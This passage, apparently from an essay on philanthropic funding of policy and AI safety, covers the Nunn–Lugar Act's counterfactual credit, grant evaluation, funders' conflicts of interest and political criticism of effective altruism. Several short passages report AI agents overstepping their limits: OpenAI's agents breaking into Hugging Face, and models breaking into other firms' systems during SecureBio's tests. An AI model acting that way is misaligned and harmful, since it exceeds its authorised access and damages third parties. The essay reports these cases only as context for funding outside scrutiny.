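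On 19 November, at the meeting Carnegie had arranged, Ash Carter briefed Nunn and Lugar on his Harvard team's study of the Soviet arsenal. Carter repeated the briefing for 16 senators over breakfast two days later. On 25 November the Senate voted 86 to 8 to provide $500 million from the Pentagon's budget, and President Bush signed the law on 12 December.

Unlike most policy grants, this case allows a rough comparison. A similar measure had been withdrawn less than two weeks before the vote, and between the two attempts senators heard research that the foundations had paid for. Nunn and Lugar said they had never seen opinion in the Senate change so abruptly. But in the same period Lugar, a Republican, had also joined Nunn, a Democrat, and supporters had begun presenting the money as protection for Americans instead of foreign aid.

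There is also evidence that the main push came from elsewhere. Senate staff already had a similar plan, and Nunn had worried about Soviet weapons before he heard Carter's briefing. Between late October and mid-November, four Soviet visitors, including the deputy minister of atomic energy, came to Washington to ask for help storing and dismantling weapons. An arms control expert told the researcher Sara Kutchesfahani that none of this would have happened without Russian involvement. In a 1999 article, Lugar seemed to give Russian warnings more credit than American research.

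Soskis concludes that Nunn might have passed a similar bill without the Harvard study, but almost certainly not as quickly. If that is right, as seems fair, the foundations can claim only that they probably sped up a law that might have passed anyway, at a time when a few months could have decided whether some weapons stayed secure. The value of their grants depends on what would have gone missing if the law had passed later, which nobody knows.

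Estimates of the grants' leverage vary widely with the assumptions. MacArthur's $5 million and about $25 million of Carnegie's Soviet-related grants add up to a cost of $30 million. If those grants raised the chance of the $500 million programme by 10 percentage points, they moved an expected $50 million, or about $1.70 per dollar granted. If they raised it by 50 points and only MacArthur's $5 million is counted, the figure is $50 per dollar. Neither calculation subtracts the value of what the Pentagon would otherwise have done with the money.

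No one can divide the credit neatly, either. A US official who had worked at Carter's Harvard centre told Kutchesfahani that Congress might have had nothing to put in a bill without the study, and that the study would never have become law without the senators' skill. He added that the study might never have reached the senators if the people involved hadn't already known one another. Carnegie had paid for years of meetings at which Carter and his colleague William Perry got to know Nunn and Lugar. A funder that copied only the study and the briefing would leave out those meetings, which were much of what Carnegie paid for.

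Some of the foundations' later contributions are easier to trace. In March 1992 Carnegie helped pay for Carter, Perry and four senators, including Nunn and Lugar, to visit Russia and Ukraine. The senators then persuaded Congress to let the programme also pay for housing for displaced officers and for converting weapons factories to civilian use. Perry later became secretary of defense, and Carter ran the programme as an assistant secretary.

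Funders give themselves more credit in their own histories. The Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Investments in Nuclear Security* (2012) states that the Harvard report led to the Act and doesn't mention the plan that Senate staff were already working on. Benedict, Platz and Schlater write in *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking* that MacArthur-supported experts began discussing the idea with the two senators at a gathering "around 1992", which is after Bush had signed the law. Benedict, who used to run MacArthur's peace and security programme, also credits the effort with deactivating over 28,000 warheads in Russia, while Soskis uses a count of 7,514 by 2009. The two figures may measure different things, but a donor comparing this case with another should use the smaller one.

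Using a famous success as the example also makes governance grants look better than they usually are. MacArthur has made nearly 2,000 nuclear grants worth about $550 million since 1984, and in describing that work it cites this law more often than any other result. A funder estimating what its next grant will achieve should consider what the whole $550 million achieved, not just the $5 million that happened to come before a breakthrough.

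### A recent case in AI

Cybench is one of the clearer recent examples in AI of a grant whose effect can be traced. Coefficient Giving funded Percy Liang at Stanford to create this set of tests, which measures how well AI models can hack into computer systems. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving reported that national AI safety institutes had adopted tests it paid for, and that Cybench had become a regular part of checks on advanced models before their release.

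Coefficient Giving gives no example of the last step, a company delaying a release or adding a safeguard because of a Cybench score. The institutes might also have built or chosen another test if Cybench hadn't existed, so the grant may mainly have saved them time. That could still be very valuable when new models arrive every few months, but it is a smaller claim than saying the grant made a model safer.

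Checking dates can prevent a more basic mistake, which is crediting a grant with work done before it. Founders Pledge gave $63,000 in 2026 to the EvalEval Coalition, which designed a common format for recording the results of AI tests. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, has adopted that format. The coalition had already built the format when it received the grant, which pays for a public dashboard of results. The adoption is good evidence that the coalition can produce something useful to a government, but it isn't a result of the grant. The same is true of Google's changes to Gemini, which came before the $500,000 that Founders Pledge and its members gave FAR.AI.

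### Judging grants when success is rare and shared

A funder can judge a grant much more easily if it writes forecasts before paying for it. A useful forecast specifies a decision, a date, and the probability of that decision with and without the grant. For example, a funder might forecast a 30% chance that an agency will require a certain test by the end of 2028 with the grant, and 25% without it. The funder will see only one of these cases, but writing down both probabilities shows how much difference it expects the grant to make. It also prevents the funder from later taking credit for a result it thought was likely anyway.

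A funder can judge its forecasts better as results accumulate. Suppose it gives each of 20 policy grants a 10% chance of success, and none succeeds. This would happen about 12% of the time if the forecasts were right, and about 67% of the time if the true chance was only 2%. A funder that had thought these two possibilities equally likely should now believe there is only about a 15% chance that its forecasts were right. Grants that depend on the same election or senator are less informative, because they tend to fail together. Forecasts of earlier steps, such as whether an official will ask for a second briefing, provide feedback sooner.

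MacArthur also set dated goals for its final nuclear programme, but without attaching probabilities to them. It aimed for a stronger system of nuclear agreements by 2025 and a negotiated deal on weapons-grade material by 2030. ORS Impact could then check progress against those goals. Its evaluation covered 228 grants to 88 organisations, worth $100.8 million. The evaluators interviewed and surveyed grantees and other experts, and commissioned a scorecard of congressional action and an analysis of how members of Congress talked about nuclear weapons.

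The evaluators also distinguished between gains that slow a decline, maintain the status quo or move policy forward. This is useful because a grant can be worthwhile even if conditions get worse. For example, grantees helped keep rival governments talking while several treaties collapsed. They also contributed to a few decisions, including those to close a plutonium plant in South Carolina and to fund research on submarine fuel that would be harder to use in weapons. But the evaluators found no sign that the wider system was becoming stable enough for the programme to reach its goal.

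Evaluators should also talk to decision-makers, preferably within months. They can begin by asking what changed the person's mind and mention the grantee only later, because people tend to be polite about a group once they know the interviewer is asking about it. Opponents and junior staff are worth interviewing too. Opponents have no reason to flatter the grantee, and staff often know who wrote a particular paragraph. A few questions help to establish what would have happened without the grant:

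- What had officials already drafted or decided before they heard from the grantee?
- Who else could have supplied the same advice, and how much later?
- Which parts of the final text came from the grantee?
- Would the grantee have done the work with someone else's money?

Soskis could answer the first question fairly well for Nunn–Lugar, but he was unsure how much of the Act came from the Harvard study and whether that study could have been written without foundation money. He was working 22 years later. A funder that asks the same questions in the first year can still get drafts and emails.

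A grantee's answers need checking because both the grantee and the programme officer who recommended the grant want it renewed. An outside evaluator helps, although the foundation still chooses and pays them. For a small grant, the cheapest check may be two phone calls to officials the grantee didn't suggest.

### Signs of a failing grant

An early sign that a grant isn't working is a progress report that counts papers, meetings and press mentions without identifying anyone who might decide differently because of them. MacArthur's grantees produced what ORS Impact called a "deep reservoir" of research on weapons material, and officials knew about it. But governments lacked the political will to adopt the global measures it supported, a problem that more research would not have solved.

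A grantee may also reach only people who already agree with it. In Congress, the evaluators saw progress mainly among a small number of members, and party divisions made it hard to reach others. Such a group may need a different messenger, sometimes one with different donors, more than a larger budget.

A funder may also keep its plan after the plan's assumptions fail. After the 2016 election, MacArthur's board approved more money for protecting existing nuclear agreements because it feared the new administration would damage them. According to the evaluators, the programme did not significantly change its methods or expected results, even though opportunities for real progress were shrinking. A funder can note at the start what would make it reconsider its plan, such as an election result or the departure of a key official, just as it can when it rejects a risk.

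Sometimes a grantee's bill passes without the part that mattered. A DNA screening law, for example, might exempt small suppliers. The grantee may honestly regard the law as a first step, so the funder should decide before the vote which provisions it is paying for.

When these signs appear, the funder has to decide whether the grantee, the strategy or the whole field is at fault. MacArthur left the field after an evaluation found that one strategy was unlikely to reach one very ambitious goal on time. The evaluation also described grantees who had used opportunities well when governments were ready to act. A funder with that evidence could instead have chosen a more modest goal and kept funding the groups most likely to be useful at the next opportunity.

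## Conflicts of interest, dependence on a few donors, and democratic objections

A funder can follow every step described so far and still choose badly because of where its money comes from. If it owns shares in an AI company, it may resist rules that would cost that company money. If it pays for most of a field, few people can correct its mistakes. Even a funder that judges well has to justify influencing laws that bind people who never chose it.

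### Shares in the companies under scrutiny

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, when the company raised $124 million. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle. Tuna told Forbes India that they wanted to put any large return back into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The magazine valued the stake at about $500 million in November 2025 and reported that neither the couple nor their foundation had a stake in OpenAI.

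The move means the couple won't profit personally, but their charities will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well. In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass criticised this link in a post on X that drew nearly 5 million views. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, he alleged that the shares help pay for METR, which tests Anthropic's models, and for a centre that supports AI journalism. He also claimed that frightening stories about AI raise the shares' value.

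Protos did not check these claims. It cites a Forbes estimate that the holding is at most 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth up to $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in the couple's foundation and bring them no personal benefit. Berger replied that the shares did not go to Coefficient Giving.

Part of the accusation is weak, because warnings about AI can lead to laws that make AI companies less valuable. They are therefore a poor way to raise Anthropic's share price, unless the laws hurt its rivals more. METR also refuses money from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models for testing. But a funder whose charities may hold billions of dollars in one company can't be a neutral judge of rules that affect that company. There are also personal ties, since Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving,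 now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei (AFP, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026).

The simplest safeguard is to sell the shares and buy a broad mix of investments. A funder that can't or won't sell can publish the size of its holding and let people with no stake decide on grants that affect the company. Moskovitz and Tuna have disclosed that the stake exists, but outsiders have to estimate its size. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing lists private investments only by general category and doesn't name Anthropic.

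The OpenAI Foundation has a much larger conflict, because nearly all its wealth is in OpenAI. Olson values its 26% stake at about $130 billion. If a $10 million grant helped pass a safety law that lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, the foundation would lose $1.3 billion, or 130 times the grant. That could lead its staff, even acting in good faith, to see other proposals as more promising.

The foundation can also appoint OpenAI's board, which gives it a more direct way to reduce risk than any grant. The directors could require the company to be more cautious without waiting for a law. An assessment of the foundation's work on AI safety should therefore cover how it uses this power as well as its grants.

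Grantees can set terms of their own. SecureBio tests AI models, including OpenAI's, for biological dangers, and also accepted the foundation's $17.2 million for detecting outbreaks. SecureBio says the grant can pay only for detection. The team that tests models has separate leadership, budgets and deliverables, and the grant doesn't limit what any part of the organisation may research, publish or say. SecureBio still raised an awkward subject in the post announcing the grant, which named OpenAI as one of three companies whose models had broken into other firms' systems during tests.

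These terms don't remove the pressure of needing the grant renewed. If the foundation stopped paying, SecureBio might have to shrink its detection work, and its leaders would know that whenever the other team prepared a critical report on an OpenAI model. A funder could reduce this pressure by promising a final year of support if it decides not to renew. The grantee could look for a second large donor and publish its test results on a fixed schedule, so that any delay would be obvious.

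### When budgets for scrutiny follow share prices

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that Redwood's money came from Coefficient Giving, which is funded mainly by a Facebook fortune. Much of the next wave of donations will come from shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that groups like Redwood investigate, so budgets for outside scrutiny would rise and fall with those companies' value.

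The table shows how much money is exposed. The Anthropic figures are based on the $965 billion valuation. The company's stockholders still have to approve its fund.

| Holder | Stake | Estimated value | Loss if the company's value halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI | $130 billion | $65 billion |
| Anthropic's planned public benefit fund | 5% of Anthropic | $48 billion | $24 billion |
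| Moskovitz and Tuna's nonprofit vehicle | Up to 0.8% of Anthropic | Up to $7.7 billion | Up to $3.9 billion |

TNW argues that a crash would cut the money for auditing AI just as the need for audits grew. The need could grow if struggling companies shrank their safety teams and rushed out products to raise revenue. But a crash would probably also slow the development of more powerful models, which would make scrutiny less urgent. It isn't clear which effect would be larger. Sudden cuts would do damage either way, because experienced evaluators who leave for other jobs may not return when funding recovers.

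A funder can protect evaluators' funding by selling some shares early. For example, a foundation with $1 billion of shares in one AI company might spend 5% of its assets, or $50 million, on evaluators each year. If the shares lost 60% of their value, that 5% would fall to $20 million. If the foundation had first sold $250 million of shares and kept the cash, it could pay the full $50 million for five years whatever happened to the company. It would, however, miss any later gain on the shares it sold.

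Older technology fortunes are a safer source of funding but not fully independent of the AI industry, since Facebook's parent company, Meta, also builds AI models. Government money would depend on elections rather than share prices.

### One funder's share of the field

Coefficient Giving had directed about $330 million to reducing AI risk by 2023, and Campos and Schiff describe it as the field's main grantmaker. Its 2024 grants for technical safety, security and field-building made up 22% to 37% of philanthropic funding for AI safety and security, based on its own estimate of the total. Its share was higher if those grants exclude its governance funding. The share has probably risen since, because it expected to spend over $1 billion on the same category of grants in 2026.

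Money on this scale shapes what people in a field believe. Campos and Schiff write that it let Open Philanthropy express its strategic preferences and ideology through training, conferences, fellowships and new organisations. They also report the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", and they attribute this uniformity partly to the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing before the large grants began. A dominant funder can unintentionally preserve such a culture by hiring and funding people who reason the way its staff do.

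Dependence on a few donors can also make criticism awkward. Asterisk, the magazine that published the debate between Berger and Rob Reich, receives money from Coefficient Giving. It discloses this, which is good practice, and says it keeps full control over what it publishes. Readers might still reasonably want some criticism of Coefficient Giving from people it doesn't fund.

The field has argued longer about Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant of $30 million to OpenAI than about any other large bet by one funder. Critics say the grant helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up dangerous technology. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety. If the critics are right, the mistake would still have done harm in a field with several large funders, but the others might have been funding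 different approaches at the same time.

Coefficient Giving accepts that it needs correcting. It says that when it was slow to expand its technical grants, it was glad the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already making such grants independently. It would like more donors to take bets it has missed.

New donors are especially useful in policy work, where it can matter who the money comes from. A malaria charity can buy the same nets with anyone's money, but a senator may want to know who funds a think tank, and the answer can determine whether the senator listens. Right-of-centre groups benefit from donors known to be right-of-centre, and groups that work on European policy benefit from European donors. The conservative groups that Good Ventures declines to fund depend entirely on such donors.

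However, a new donor doesn't necessarily bring a different judgment. If a conservative donor funds only what Coefficient Giving recommends, the grantee may gain credibility, but the field still relies on the same people to choose grants. A donor who wants to correct for the largest funder's blind spots should get at least some advice from other sources. Longview Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund both assess grants independently of Coefficient Giving.

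### Checking the claim of two to five times

In an October 2025 article, Coefficient Giving claimed that it can usually offer outside donors grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant. It gave reasons for the claim but no calculations, and it invited donors who can give at least $250,000 a year to get in touch.

Some of the advantage may come from matching, because a new donor's dollar can let some grantees accept roughly one more dollar from Good Ventures. Let v be the good a grantee does per dollar, with Good Ventures' marginal grant set at 1. The new donor's dollar does v units of good. It also moves a Good Ventures dollar from the marginal grant to the better grantee, which adds v − 1. The total is 2v − 1.

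With full matching, a grantee has to be only 1.5 times as good as the marginal one to reach the lower figure of two, and three times as good to reach five. Without matching, it has to be two to five times as good. The claim is therefore more believable for policy groups that limit their dependence on one donor than for research groups that would take any amount from anyone.

A donor could test it in several ways:

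- **Blind scoring.** Mix a sample of the grants recommended to outside donors with Good Ventures' weakest recent AI grants, remove the labels, and pay independent assessors to score them all.
- **Grantees' accounts.** Check whether Good Ventures' payments really rose after a new donor gave, and by how much.
- **Written forecasts.** Ask what each recommended grant should achieve and by when, then count the successes.

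Independent assessors matter because Coefficient Giving once estimated the cost-effectiveness of its own global health grants at about three times GiveWell's estimate. If it has overrated its recommendations to outside donors by the same factor, they are really about 0.7 to 1.7 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grant. A donor would then gain much less from its advice, and might do worse than that marginal grant.

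The claim is also over a year old. Coefficient Giving's AI spending has grown a great deal since, and other donors have added money. The advantage is smaller now if outside donors have already funded the best opportunities, but it could be greater if Good Ventures has had to fund weaker grants to spend its larger budget. A new donor should ask for an updated figure. Even a favorable figure wouldn't prove that AI safety is a better cause than malaria, because it compares AI grants only with each other.

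### Private wealth and public policy

Reich's objection applies even to a funder with no conflicts of interest in a field with many other donors. In the debate published by Asterisk, he called large-scale philanthropy "the direction of private assets toward public influence". He considers this a form of power, which in a democracy deserves scrutiny and not just gratitude. In his example, Bill Gates watches a documentary about a foreign school curriculum while exercising and decides to try it in American schools. Reich sometimes has ideas about education too, but he can't afford to pilot them.

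The public also helps pay for that power through tax deductions. Berger said in the same debate that a donor in the top tax bracket can receive an effective subsidy approaching two to one, while someone who doesn't itemise deductions gets none. The richest donors therefore direct the largest amounts of forgone tax revenue.

Reich would keep large foundations. He thinks they can pay for long experiments that governments and companies avoid, then present the results to voters or legislatures, who decide whether to adopt them. He thinks the danger of rule by the rich grows as donors try to change policy more directly. By this standard, a trial of cheap respirators is easy to defend because officials can ignore it. A campaign for a particular DNA screening law is harder to defend, although elected legislators still have the final vote. A funder that wants to meet Reich's standard can publish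 the evidence for and against its proposals and disclose which groups it pays to promote them.

Berger sees large donations as an extension of ordinary giving, in which people act on their own idea of a good world, and he thinks Reich demands too much public justification. Reich answers that wanting to express a moral view doesn't entitle anyone to tax breaks and protection from accountability. Reich's argument seems stronger on public policy, because a grant that changes a law affects people who don't share the donor's view.

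Berger has a better argument about who benefits. He told Smith that philanthropy is the right source of money for causes that have a strong ethical case but no clear market, and that most voters wouldn't support. A child who needs a malaria vaccine can't vote in American elections or pay enough to interest a drug company, and people who aren't born yet can't vote at all.

AI safety may no longer be such a cause. In a 2026 Politico poll, 63% of Americans said AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity (Forlini, 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). If most voters want stronger rules, Berger's argument is weaker for AI policy grants than for malaria vaccines. But the poll also makes it hard to argue that donors are forcing a fringe worry on the public. Their money may matter mainly because millions of mildly worried people rarely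 organise as well as a few companies with a lot to lose.

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) promises that none of the shares in the company's planned fund will pay for lobbying or political giving in any country, but the promise covers only the fund. The company itself is giving $20 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that promotes AI safeguards, because it says it didn't want to stand aside while others with vast resources opposed those safeguards. Its founders and employees can also spend their own money on politics. Anthropic will own the fund outright, so the promise depends on the company choosing to keep it.

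### Donor-funded staff in Washington

In 2023 reporters began to write about AI advisers in Washington whose salaries came partly from philanthropists. *DC vs. Silicon Valley* describes a "small army" of effective altruists, backed by technology billionaires, and claims that they dominate how the White House, Congress and think tanks approach AI.

In the September 2025 Fox News article *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, an unnamed former defence official said that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had deliberately placed people in government and at its contractors who shared his fears about AI. RAND replied that Matheny values a wide range of views and wants to encourage talented young people to enter public service, and that RAND doesn't approach AI mainly as an existential threat.

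Matheny's own words are better evidence than the anonymous official's. In a 2017 speech, he openly urged effective altruists to take government jobs, saying that even "fairly junior positions" could carry great influence. Supporters of many causes take government jobs for the same reason. Donor-funded fellowships pose a particular danger because busy staff may welcome a free expert without realising which other experts they aren't hearing from.

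A fellowship programme can reduce that danger by telling the office and the public who funds it. The office should choose from candidates with different views, and the donor should have no say in what the fellow works on. The donor could also pay for some fellows who doubt its priorities. The donor would lose some influence, but officials would have less reason to suspect the programme of serving one side.

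### The attacks of 2026

Roytburg (2025) reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy effective altruists. The sum is conceivable, since Coefficient Giving expected to spend more than that in 2026 alone. But much of this spending is publicly disclosed, and people can worry about AI without being influenced by wealthy donors.

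In September 2026 the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". That month a memo by a political adviser to Trump circulated in the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) quotes the memo's claim that effective altruism puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The memo names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as one of the people who built the movement's network. Amodei says he isn't a member.

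Forlini describes the attacks as an attempt to discredit worries about AI before they lead to legislation, and finds that public concern seems to have grown since the campaign began. A funder shouldn't dismiss every criticism because of that motive. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, makes the narrower charge that Anthropic's allies back organisations warning about AI. Readers have a right to know about such backing because it affects how much they should trust a group's word, though it doesn't show whether a particular warning is correct.

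Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired the founders of effective altruism, defends the movement in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*. He points out that donors have given more than $2.6 billion to charities GiveWell recommends, and GiveWell estimates these donations will save over 340,000 lives. That is a good answer to the claim that effective altruists don't care about living people, but most of the dispute is about who should influence AI policy.

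Some criticism comes from the left. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* argues that the philosophy gives very rich people moral cover for gathering more wealth and power, although it accepts that humbler followers often fund worthy projects. Forlini cites a survey finding that about 70% of the movement's members lean left, so ties to the movement are a particular handicap with Republican officials. This adds to the case for conservative donors, who could support AI policy groups with no connection to the movement.

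Funders may also face legal pressure. On 2 September 2026 the Senate Finance Committee (2026) wrote to the Treasury to ask about reports that officials planned to review the tax-exempt status of left-leaning nonprofits, including the Open Society Foundations. The letter doesn't name any funder of work on AI risk. According to the letter, federal law also forbids senior executive officials to ask the tax authorities to audit a particular taxpayer. Even so, a foundation whose grantees depend on it alone could ask how long each grantee would survive if the foundation's payments stopped during an investigation, and help the most vulnerable build a reserve.

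### Future catastrophes and present harms

Other critics accept that AI needs controlling but think funders worry about the wrong dangers. Campos and Schiff distinguish people who study extreme risks from people who work on AI ethics, which covers discrimination, surveillance, lost jobs and the power of large companies. People who work on AI ethics often regard extinction as speculative, whereas they can already document harm from existing systems.

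*Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an Economist editorial republished by Hindustan Times, makes a broader version of the argument. Extinction is so terrible that, in crude arithmetic, even a small chance of it outweighs the needs of people alive today. Nobody can estimate such chances well, so the calculation can justify almost anything. The editorial also warns that a small group of people in Silicon Valley could decide that only they can be trusted with AI, but it credits effective altruists with repeatedly predicting the technology's rapid progress.

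So far, spending on catastrophic risk has not deprived global health of funding at Coefficient Giving. Global health has received the largest share of Moskovitz and Tuna's giving, according to Forbes India, and the $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations is about half of what Coefficient Giving was on track to spend in 2026. This funding doesn't help researchers who study discrimination by AI systems, because they compete for the money that funders set aside for AI.

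Some grants could serve both groups. Independent auditors and rules requiring companies to disclose how their models behave would help address both discrimination and dangerous abilities, although each needs its own tests. The two groups also share concerns about manipulation, privacy and job losses. Funding such work might win allies for AI laws that neither group could pass alone.

The case for preventing catastrophes can also be made without counting trillions of future people. Shulman and Thornley count only people alive today in their argument for government spending, and an engineered pandemic would kill many of the same poor people whom critics want to help. A funder can recalculate the value of each of its grants with future generations left out. It can then move the grants that no longer meet its funding standard into a separate budget with a fixed limit, so that grants based on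 the most speculative estimates can't take money from the rest.
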